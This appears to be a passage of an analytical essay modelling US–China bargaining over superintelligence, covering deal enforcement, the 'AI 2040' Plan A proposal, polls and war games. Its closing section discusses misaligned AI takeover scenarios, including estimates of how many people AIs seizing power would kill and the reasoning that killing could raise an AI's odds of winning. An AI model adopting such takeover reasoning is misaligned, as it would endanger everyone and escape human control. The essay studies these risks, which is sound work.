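If a government thinks a deal would save no lives, a greater fear of deaths won't make it more willing to sign and can make it less willing. Suppose the leader in the example expects its rival to cheat by secretly building a careless system, and therefore puts the risk at 15 per cent with a deal and 10 per cent with a race. It will accept a deal for 85 per cent of power if its w is 0, but will refuse even a promise of 100 per cent if its w is 5. Persuading this government to care more about deaths would make a deal less likely, whereas evidence that its rival could not cheat might change its mind.

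### The side that fears deaths more gives up more

The table uses the original risks again and shows how each side's w affects the terms. For simplicity, the last column assumes that the two sides settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range.

| Leader's w | Other side's w | Leader's share that both accept | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73–82% | 78% |
| 5 | 0 | 33–82% | 57% |
| 0 | 5 | 73–100% | 87% |
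| 5 | 5 | 33–100% | 66% |

If only the leader comes to fear deaths more, it loses about 20 points of power. It should still sign an agreement, because by its own values 57 per cent is much better than the race. But its rival, which doesn't share this concern for human life, gains from it.

The rival can gain a larger share by making the race deadlier. Suppose w is 5 for the leader and 0 for the rival. If the rival visibly cuts its safety testing, raising the risk that a race kills everyone from 10 to 15 per cent, the leader's share at the midpoint falls from 57 to 43 per cent. The rival loses little by making this threat, because it considers everyone's death no worse than defeat.

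The leader therefore has a reason to hide its fear. If it has a w of 5 but convinces its rival that its w is 0, the midpoint rises to 78 per cent. The rival can bluff too. If each claims that it would rather everyone died than live under the other (a w of −1), their demands will add up to more than there is to divide. Each knows that its own claim is false but does not know that the other is bluffing too.

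### Hidden strength and hidden fear

Talking may not expose these bluffs. Fearon shows that if a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will say whatever gets it the best terms, so its rival learns nothing from what it says. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders mostly discounted such warnings, since Russia would have had reason to make them even if it didn't intend to fight. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

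A signal of resolve is more convincing if a less determined state would not risk sending it. Mobilising an army is one such signal, but it can start a war. Similarly, a government that wanted to prove it had little fear of an AI catastrophe might have to risk causing one, for example by deploying a powerful system with little testing.

States may also disagree about who would win. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have helped them counter it.

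AI projects are hard to judge from outside too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. Developers may also keep their best models to themselves. If a government revealed a breakthrough to get better terms, its rival might copy it or attack the project.

Fear of deaths makes disagreement about strength less dangerous. In the example, if w is 0 for both sides, no split satisfies both once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 109 per cent. The limit rises to 127 per cent if w is 1 and 198 per cent if w is 5. Two governments with a w of 5 could each be 95 per cent sure of victory and still prefer an even split to the race. This assumes that they agree about the danger, but a government that is overconfident about winning may also be overconfident about safety.

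Fear also discourages hard bargaining. Suppose the leader makes a single final offer and thinks its rival's w is equally likely to be 0 or 5. An offer of 18.4 per cent satisfies the rival in either case. An offer of nothing satisfies the rival only if its w is 5, and otherwise starts a race. The leader should risk offering nothing if its own w is below 1.25, and offer 18.4 per cent if its own w is higher.

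### Goods that cannot be divided

Only one side can have a decisive strategic advantage, but authority over territory and the resources that superintelligence brings are much easier to divide.

Fearon doubts that many disputes between states are about things that cannot be divided. States can pay each other, link one issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to share out construction contracts without a war. He accepts that domestic politics may rule such solutions out. In 1870 France and Prussia fought after a dispute over who would be king of Spain, and probably nobody considered having the candidates take turns. If both sides hold the same thing sacred, offering to draw lots for it may cause offence.

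Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose two equal sides toss a coin for sole control of superintelligence, which the winner can then build with a 2 per cent risk. Before the toss, both prefer this to a race with a 10 per cent risk. Afterwards, the loser can accept having no power or start the race anyway with an even chance of winning. It should keep its word only if it fears deaths enough, with a w above about 5.6. If its w is lower, somebody has to enforce the result.

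### Promises that a winner can break

Fearon compares two states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing anyone who cheats, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't punish the other. Fearon shows that no peaceful division can hold if striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fear of deaths raises these costs, which makes peace easier to keep.

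Commitment can fail even if striking first brings no advantage. A state that expects its rival to grow much stronger may attack now because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. The rival may promise to stay moderate, but it can't bind itself to that promise. German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing power.

Superintelligence could create an extreme version of this problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country which develops it alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. When a state breaks a treaty, other countries normally punish it by cutting trade or military cooperation. They could not meaningfully constrain a state with that much power, so they may prefer to attack before it gains the advantage.

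A side's share of a deal can also give it the power to take more later. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Fearon thinks both sides wished to avoid the war that followed. Similarly, if a deal gives one side most of the advanced chips, that side can use them to build the system that lets it take the rest.

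A greater fear of deaths reduces how much each side needs to trust the other, but it doesn't make a promise enforceable. Suppose two equal sides agree on an even split, and a side gets nothing if the other breaks the deal. The table shows how likely the other side must be to keep its word for signing to be better than racing.

| Weight on deaths (w) | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 76% |
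| 5 | 10% |

Fear of deaths can also stop a side from breaking a deal while doing so is dangerous. Suppose breaking the deal would give one side a 95 per cent chance of winning but raise the risk that everyone dies from 2 to 10 per cent. That side should keep the deal if its w is above about 4.6. But once it has a superintelligence it can control, it may be able to take the rest without killing anyone, and then fear of deaths would give it no reason to keep the deal, even if its w were 100.

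### Ways to make a deal hold

Forethought considers several ways to enforce a power split without a higher authority. One is for both sides to grow at the same pace and punish small breaches before they become decisive. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, no single breach is enough to win, and both care about the benefits of future cooperation. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arms similarly relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other.

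Balanced growth might fail if one side secretly makes a breakthrough. If cheating raises a side's chance of taking everything from 50 to 55 per cent, its rival has time to respond, but if the chance rises to 95 per cent before anyone notices, retaliation may come too late.

The two sides could also make a shorter agreement that divides only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, then negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica would become. But if one side is stronger at the review, it will demand better terms. Suppose two equal sides with a w of 1 agree to share power equally, and one of them later has a 90 per cent chance of winning a race. The midpoint of the new bargaining range gives it 87 per cent. Both sides can foresee this, so they may spend the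 first agreement racing to become stronger.

Fearon's discussion suggests that the rising side could partly remedy this by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. A leading AI power could likewise share chips or models with its rival, but it would lose some of its lead, and a dangerous model would be in more hands.

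AI might also let governments make binding commitments. A government could have an AI system punish any breach of a deal, even when punishment no longer served any purpose. Unlike a crude doomsday device, the system could match its response to the size of the breach. A government could also install a system that would damage its own side if that government broke the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests a gentler version, in which the superintelligence refuses to help its owner disempower other nations.

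These systems are hard to check because an inspector would have to confirm that the AI will do what its owner claims and that the owner has no second system without the restriction. A false alarm could also trigger automatic retaliation. A side with a high w should therefore be more reluctant to rely on it, unless the punishment would kill few people.

Both sides could instead build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military run by AI systems. In the past, a world police force strong enough to restrain great powers would have been worth capturing. Forethought thinks AI could reduce this danger because the two sides would design the system jointly and could in principle make it tamper-proof and easy to verify. But if they made a mistake in the design, they might be unable to overrule the system. A slower approach is to merge some functions until each side depends on the other, as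 European countries did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. Goldstein and Salib (2025), whom Forethought cites, propose that major powers develop frontier AI jointly.

The remaining proposal relies on sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang developed a version in 2025 called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each side keeps the ability to disable the other's AI projects, so neither expects to finish superintelligence alone. This requires less of the two sides than an enforcer would, because neither has to trust the other's promises. But each still has to discover a dangerous project in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

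Fear of deaths can make a threat of sabotage less or more credible, depending on how dangerous the rival's project is. Suppose a side will lose its half of all power if its rival finishes. Sabotage has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills everyone, and otherwise has an even chance of stopping the project. If the project endangers nobody, sabotage makes sense only if w is below 2.25, so a rival that knows the side fears deaths more than this can ignore the threat. If the project has more than about an 18 per cent chance of killing everyone, sabotage reduces the total risk of everyone dying, so a greater fear of deaths makes the threat more credible.

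Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work, but it is more hopeful than not and suggests combining them. It also warns that decision-makers may find the AI-based methods too strange or untested to rely on, especially early, when a deal would be most valuable.

### Whether the race is a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more optimistic about cooperation. People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually assume that it would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. The paper accepts these assumptions and argues that they make racing self-defeating. Rivals would have reason to attack a US project to build it. A system that improved fast enough to give such an advantage would be especially hard to control. And even if the project succeeded, the few people in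 charge of it could overthrow American democracy.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustration, on the reading that fits their text, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so inspections need not be perfect.

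In this argument, states put first their own survival as states, not the survival of their people. Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's mercy as equal to human extinction, which amounts to setting w at 0. In their example, the United States can build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. If it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which ends in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

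A state that considered extinction worse might not. Suppose loss of control would kill everyone and China's system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. Waiting then carries a 2 per cent risk of extinction and an 18 per cent risk of Chinese dominance. The United States should wait if its w is above 1.25. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. They call this an extreme position and say their argument doesn't depend on it.

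That conclusion holds only because it assumes that states want security and not dominance. A state that wants only to stay independent has nothing to gain by racing alone, because it gets everything it wants if both sides hold back. But suppose that a state would also like to rule others, and that racing alone would bring it full control with a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, while mutual restraint would leave it half of all power with a 2 per cent risk. If it gives the deaths themselves no weight (w = 0), it should hold back only if half of all power gives it at least 92 per cent of what it wants from full control. If it counts everyone's death as five times as bad as full control is good (w = 5), 51 per cent is enough.

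Some states are probably not so easily satisfied. Fearon also assumes that leaders mostly want to keep the territory and power they have, but he mentions Hitler as a possible exception. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" through AI. He may want that superiority for protection, but a Chinese official can't be sure.

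A state that races alone may also face less danger than two states racing each other, because it has time to be careful. If its risk is only 3 per cent, a state with a w of 0 should hold back only if half of all power gives it 99 per cent of what it wants. Katzke and Futerman would reply that its rivals would notice the project and attack it, but that is a good reason to hold back only if they can notice in time.

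They think detection is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They acknowledge that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They expect this to be a smaller problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, whose military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. But a company could use the same data centre to train a civilian model and then a much more dangerous successor, and satellite images would not show when the company had switched. They also accept that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make a project harder to find.

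### Agreeing before anyone understands the terms

Even if two sides could enforce an early deal, they might regret signing it. Forethought compares them to children, whom we don't allow to marry or take on debts because they may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, who were living through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government that signs away half the resources of space might make a similar mistake, and later generations might never be able to correct it.

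A side can regret a deal that was wise when it signed. If two sides that seem equal agree to share power and one later turns out to have been certain to win, it will wish it hadn't signed, just as someone whose house never burns down might wish she hadn't bought insurance. The stronger objection to a deal is that a side may have reasoned badly from what it knew at the time. A government that greatly fears deaths is especially prone to this, because it has the most reason to sign quickly and accept poor terms.

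Forethought suggests letting a future AI model cancel a deal if the model judges that the deal was badly conceived when the parties made it. It discusses this mainly for private contracts, which courts can already cancel in extreme cases. Between great powers, the safeguard would weaken the commitment. The side that pulled ahead would have a strong reason to claim it had made an honest mistake, and the other side would have to trust whoever judged the claim.

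Another safeguard is to limit how much anyone can sign away. Forethought mentions a cap of 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim on future resources. Applied to its example of the United States and China, such a cap would leave the winner with about 9,500 units and the loser with about 500. If each tenfold increase is worth the same, this would give the two countries nearly four-fifths of what they would gain from an even split. But they would still race for the other 90 per cent, so the cap might do little to prevent deaths.

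## Whose preferences decide among publics, leaders and AI companies

Citizens would suffer most of the deaths from a race for superintelligence, but they would not decide whether to call it off. An agreement to split power would need Xi Jinping's consent, a US president willing to propose it, and compliance, voluntary or forced, from US AI companies. Xi, the president and the companies' leaders may each weigh deaths against control differently from the public.

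### Why leaders may want control more

Two people who fear extinction equally can have different weights on deaths (w) if one has more to gain from control. Suppose a citizen thinks everyone's death would be ten times as bad as her country's dominance would be good, so her w is 10. Her president fears extinction just as much, but he would command the winning system himself and values that five times as much as she values dominance, so his w is 2.

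In the earlier example with deaths, the leading country has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If that is their country and every unit of power is worth the same, the citizen should accept even a deal that leaves it with no power, while the president should accept only a deal that gives it at least 57 per cent of the power.

A leader who concedes can also lose his office or his life. Suppose a ruler's country has a 10 per cent chance of winning the race, and he expects his enemies at home to execute him if he agrees to a deal that leaves it in second place. If the race carries a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, he has a 9 per cent chance of surviving by racing and no chance if he takes the deal. A promise of safe exile might persuade him to accept the deal when a larger share for his country would not.

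Most wars kill soldiers and civilians while leaders stay fairly safe. Extinction would kill leaders too, so even a selfish leader has reason to fear it. But an elderly president has fewer years to lose than most citizens and more reason to hurry.

In a July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls company heads and presidents the "hardest case" for a deal, because they might be tempted to race and then rule the world. He thinks even they should hesitate, because a president could lose a power struggle with the company that built the system, or provoke a frightened rival into assassination or nuclear war. If his country has an 80 per cent chance of winning and he has a 50 per cent chance of ending up in charge of it, his own chance of ruling is only 40 per cent, before counting the risk of death.

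Companies can profit from an AI race long before anyone wins it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how firms with defence contracts promoted the idea of a contest with China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. Their executives may have believed what they said, but they had a financial reason to say it whether or not they did.

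### What Americans tell pollsters

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow" (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The poll also asked how important various aims should be for the US government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and nearly the same share gave that rating to protecting workers. About half gave it to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

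Respondents rated human control and competition with China separately and did not have to give up one for the other, so their ratings don't establish that Americans care more about keeping humans in charge than about keeping Americans in charge. Someone who considers both aims very important might choose either if she could not have both.

We also can't tell from the answers whether people were thinking of deaths. Respondents could have taken "human control" to refer to extinction, a machine dictatorship or a chatbot that ignores instructions. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill "everybody". The same person can say that AI is moving too fast out of both fear for jobs and fear of death.

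CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports similar views from 2,051 adults surveyed in September 2026. They were hopeful about scientific advances and worried about jobs. They wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but also to stay ahead of China. A government could do both if a slower America still led. If slowing down meant losing the lead, the poll gives little guidance on which to give up.

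Roussel and colleagues cite a poll about waiting until superintelligence is demonstrably safe, which comes closer to a question about a ban. But people could agree to wait because they fear death or because they fear losing control, and they could still want their own country to build superintelligence first once it was safe. A pollster would have to offer them a trade to learn what they would concede, such as equality with China in return for a fall in the risk of extinction from 10 to 2 per cent.

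A president also pays more attention to some voters than to others. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, and Republicans were more likely to consider competition with China highly important. Donald Trump's own party therefore puts less pressure on him to slow AI development than the national figures suggest, although 67 per cent of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI.

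Adults under 30 were more worried about the pace than those over 60. We would expect this if people were protecting their own remaining years, but the young also have longer careers ahead of them, so their worry may again be about jobs.

### What players do in war games

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, has run about 100 war games on advanced AI development. He told 80,000 Hours that in most of them the United States and China never agreed to shut AI down. In a fair number they did, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control, when it was too late.

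Players can change course like this without changing their values. Suppose w is 1 for the leader in the earlier example. If it thinks the race and a deal each carry a 2 per cent risk of killing everyone, it should demand 80 per cent of power. If its estimate for the race rises to 10 per cent while the deal's risk stays the same, it should accept 65 per cent of power, and at 50 per cent it should accept a deal that gives it nothing. An AI going rogue could easily raise a player's estimate that far.

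I would be wary of using these games to predict how real governments will behave, or to argue that they will reach a deal, because the organisers decide how dangerous the imaginary AI is and the players don't risk losing a real country.

 

### What the two countries would share under Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends a deal between governments called "Plan A". The scenario is not meant as a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

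The two countries would share some things and keep others.

| Subject | Terms under Plan A |
|---|---|
| Research | Companies publish their algorithms and training methods, so the United States loses its lead in these |
| Trained models | Customers everywhere can use them, but companies keep the underlying files private |
| Chips | Both countries inspect the factories and data centres, and the United States keeps its advantage in quantity |
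| Capabilities | Both countries raise a common ceiling at the same rate |
| New data centres | Each country can disable or seize the other's if the deal collapses |

The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that each could seize the other's without bombing its home territory. Both could also use chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code.

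In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, explains its safeguards against cheating. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In the mid-2030s, both countries would pause at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work on safety.

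The plan also limits economic growth, because unequal growth could undo the balance. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. The two countries would confine the fastest growth to zones that both can monitor.

An epilogue extends the division to space. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, people would receive sellable claims on distant resources, so those who were rich before AGI could end up owning far more galaxies than everyone else. The essay objects that resources can buy extra years of life, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one. Even people who care only about their own survival would then have reason to fight for a larger share.

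Plan A raises this concern too. If people expect bargaining power to determine their share, they may spend the crucial years trying to gain power. One remedy it discusses is to hand out 10 per cent of the resources now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium.

### Why both governments might sign

Kokotajlo gives Americans three reasons to want the deal: they might lose control of AI, a president or company head might use it to become a dictator, and other countries might start a world war to prevent American dominance. An official who dismisses the first danger could still want the deal because of one of the others.

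China's main reason for agreeing to Plan A would be that it is behind. It would get American algorithms and an enforced tie in capabilities, which is better than losing. But Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously yet and believe their position will improve with time. As long as they hold these views, he expects them to refuse.

He guesses that the United States is the less likely of the two to want a deal, because a country in the lead can more easily convince itself that things are fine. The people leading the race have even less reason to sign. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the authors as saying that the plan should appeal to everyone worried about concentrated power "except for the people in whom the power would concentrate by default". They expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies.

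According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says their individual estimates range from 3 to 15 per cent. Even if governments adopt the plan, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### Doubts about the deal

Friedman argues that a shared danger does not settle a dispute over relative power. Beijing would want a deal that gave it American algorithms and time to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington would least want to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

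Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, discusses a worry from the commentator Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would never accept a deal that made American superiority official. If American leaders insist on superiority, no deal would be acceptable to both countries. Zvi would happily trade away half of the reachable universe, but recognises that others may not.

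Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can adjust the terms, for example by letting the United States keep more chips in return for its algorithms. That could work if each country mainly wants security, but it won't if both want to be visibly first.

Friedman also thinks Plan A assumes too quickly that Chinese leaders will agree once they understand the danger. They might understand it and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger one subject to foreign inspection. For the Communist Party, transparency could mean losing power at home, and it isn't obvious that any share of the world's chips would make up for that.

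They may also doubt that they are losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. This is a fair reply, but it means that each side may want a deal only when the other does not.

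The same critic complains that the deal includes no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the president phones Xi and they threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. A government might hesitate to let its rival cripple its economy if the only other way to settle a dispute is for their leaders to shout at each other. Kokotajlo invited the critic to suggest something better, but maintained that even this deal would improve on an unregulated race.

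Critics disagree about what an American president could do at home. Friedman points out that Congress, the courts and private owners could obstruct him. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement asked why the government wouldn't just take over the AI companies. A takeover would make a deal easier to carry out, but would also give the president more of the power that might tempt him to break it.

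The public could lose even if the deal held. Plan A lets governments monitor most uses of AI, with some protection for private conversations. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argued that the governments and companies carrying out the plan would prefer a version without those protections, which would give them more power. The two governments can threaten each other, but ordinary citizens take no part in the negotiations.

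Many critics reject the plan because they doubt that superintelligence is coming soon. Vitalik Buterin, a software developer whom Zvi quotes, is unsure whether it is, and suggests that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them appeared, the sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that people would keep to the agreement, since they have ignored earlier signs.

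### Slowing down without sharing power

Suppose a slowdown lowers the risk that everyone dies from 10 to 2 per cent, but the winner still takes everything. If neither side's chance of winning changes, both should prefer the slowdown even if w is 0, because each is more likely to be alive to enjoy victory.

The leader has more to consider if a slowdown lets its rival catch up. The table shows how large the leader's w must be to make a slowdown worthwhile when its chance of winning a race is 80 per cent.

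| Leader's chance of winning after the slowdown | Smallest w at which it should agree |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0 or even lower |
| 70% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 |

A slowdown that lets a rival catch up reduces the leader's expected power, even if nobody mentions power in the agreement. The rival may still end up with nothing. Plan A goes further than a simple slowdown because it keeps several companies and countries near the frontier.

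Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should perhaps regulate its own AI companies before approaching China. He suggests requiring them to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, down from about half by his estimate. This might slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects China to catch up only a little, because much Chinese progress builds on American work. The United States could do this without another country's agreement, but the policy would give no guarantees to China or anyone else who lost the race.

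### What the statements of 2026 reveal

By October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump was resisting one because he feared China would gain an advantage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued for slowing down in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Trump's position is consistent with many weights on deaths. With a w of 2, he should accept a slowdown that cut the American chance of winning from 80 to 60 per cent, but refuse one that cut it to 50. If he thinks a slowdown would not make AI safer, he should refuse it at any w. He may also be thinking about jobs, donors or the midterm elections.

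The companies' statements are just as ambiguous. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic published a post on how to keep America ahead in AI that defended limits on China's access to advanced chips. The company could, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down and America to stay ahead. A slowdown for all would set back a leading company much less than stopping alone, and it might protect the company's lead. So a company's call for a general slowdown could come from fear of mass death, commercial interest or both.

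The two governments' own agreements, on a dialogue about AI and on keeping humans involved in military decisions, require much smaller concessions. A government could accept both while racing for sole control. It would reveal more about its priorities by opening its data centres to inspectors or giving its rival the means to switch them off, because either step would leave it worse off if the rival kept racing.

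Even a sincere refusal may not last. Kokotajlo points out that the Trump administration went from opposing AI regulation to halting the deployment of one of Anthropic's Claude models over fears that users could get around its safeguards. New evidence of danger would have been enough to cause that change, even if the president valued lives no more than before.

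## Whether people would give AI systems control in exchange for their lives

In every deal discussed so far, humans of some kind end up in charge. An AI system that wanted to decide what happens to the universe over billions of years could instead promise everyone now alive a long and comfortable life and keep nearly everything else. Someone who cares mostly about present deaths might accept.

The AI would give up little by keeping people alive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt expects that AIs in full control would by default expand industry so fast that people could no longer live on Earth, perhaps because the oceans boiled. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers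 might use only a trillionth, though he counts this as death for anyone who would object to it.

A commenter called Paul gave a similar range, a billionth to a trillionth, in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

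But even if keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources, the AI would still need a reason to do it. The essay itself argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them, because it could use all the sun's energy and let the Earth freeze, and because people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival to it. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell sharply, and those that remain are alive because some people like having them around.

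### How many people would die in a takeover

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs (those that act against their developers' intentions) seized all power, on average about half of the people now alive would die. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25 per cent. He warns that the subject is very speculative and that he put little effort into the notes.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
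|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people on average |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The estimate of whether people would survive industrial expansion depends on whether AIs would have any motive to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive, either because they cared a little or because somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate them. He thinks a slight motive would fail to protect people about 15 per cent of the time, because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or neglected such a small task. This leaves about a 72 per cent chance that most people survive the expansion (0.85 × 0.85), which he raises slightly because the AIs may not want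 to expand quickly.

During the takeover itself, sparing people could reduce an AI's expected gains by much more than a billionth. AIs that are still fairly weak may be more likely to win, or to keep power afterwards, if they kill many people. If killing everyone raised an AI's chance of winning from 98 to 99 per cent, sparing them would reduce its expected gains by about 1 per cent, which is ten million times as much. A slight concern for people would not be enough to save them. Surrender might save them, because an AI that nobody resists has less reason to kill.

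One reader of the notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. By the same arithmetic, industrial expansion would kill most people in roughly nine takeovers out of ten. The reader also described a hypothetical AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. This AI would give up to about 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would not give them more than they needed to survive.

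Another critic thinks a takeover would kill either very few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, the critic argues, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals and power grids also keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise sharply. The critic compares this to fatal airliner accidents. About half of those accidents kill everyone on board, and only a few kill around 50% of the people on board.

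This critic gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny group alive, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. The critic concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average.

That figure seems to leave out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If the middle group of outcomes kills half of humanity on average, the average death toll across the first two groups is (29 + 4)/37, or 89 per cent. But if 20 of the remaining 63 percentage points were peaceful takeovers, the average would fall to 58 per cent, close to Greenblatt's estimate. The argument that a death toll near half of humanity is unlikely is more convincing than the 89 per cent figure.

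The earlier *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) also estimates control separately from deaths, using precedents and analogies such as human intelligence and corporations. They gave an average chance of 16 to 26 per cent that AGI would have control by 2070 of the resources humans now control, but only 0.03 to 4 per cent that it would cause human extinction, depending on how he combined them. These figures are starting points for a forecast and don't include what researchers have since learned about AI systems.

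### If nobody dies

A takeover that kills nobody is harmless to someone who counts only present lives, and may even be good if the AIs cure diseases, but it is still a vast loss to someone who values human control. If losing human control is a loss of 1 and the deaths of everyone alive would add w, with each death counted equally, then a peaceful takeover is a loss of 1 and one that kills half of humanity on average is a loss of 1 + 0.5w.

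| Weight on deaths (w) | Share of the loss that remains if nobody dies |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 9 | 18% |
| 100 | 2% |

Greenblatt says that, on typical worldviews, people probably shouldn't act very differently if a takeover would kill 90 per cent of people on average rather than 25 per cent. That is reasonable for someone who gives present deaths little weight (a low w). But the two figures differ by more than 5 billion deaths, so someone who cares mostly about present lives should want to know which is right.

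A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* wrote that most people care much more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls the distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if AIs would probably let people live, it is misleading to frighten people with near-certain death to protect a future they care less about. The essay's author agreed that many people say they have these priorities, but guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken.

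The author gave no evidence for this guess. Schubert and colleagues changed many people's answers about extinction by describing a very good future, but they did not say who would be in charge of it.

### Bargaining with AIs of similar strength

If AIs can't be sure of winning a war, they may have to offer people more than survival. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein takes Fearon's model of bargaining between states and applies it to humans and AIs of roughly human ability. Suppose AIs have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of all resources. On average, they can then expect war to leave them with 24 per cent of the original total (0.3 × 0.8), and humans can expect 56 per cent, so both sides prefer any deal that gives the AIs between 24 and 44 per cent.

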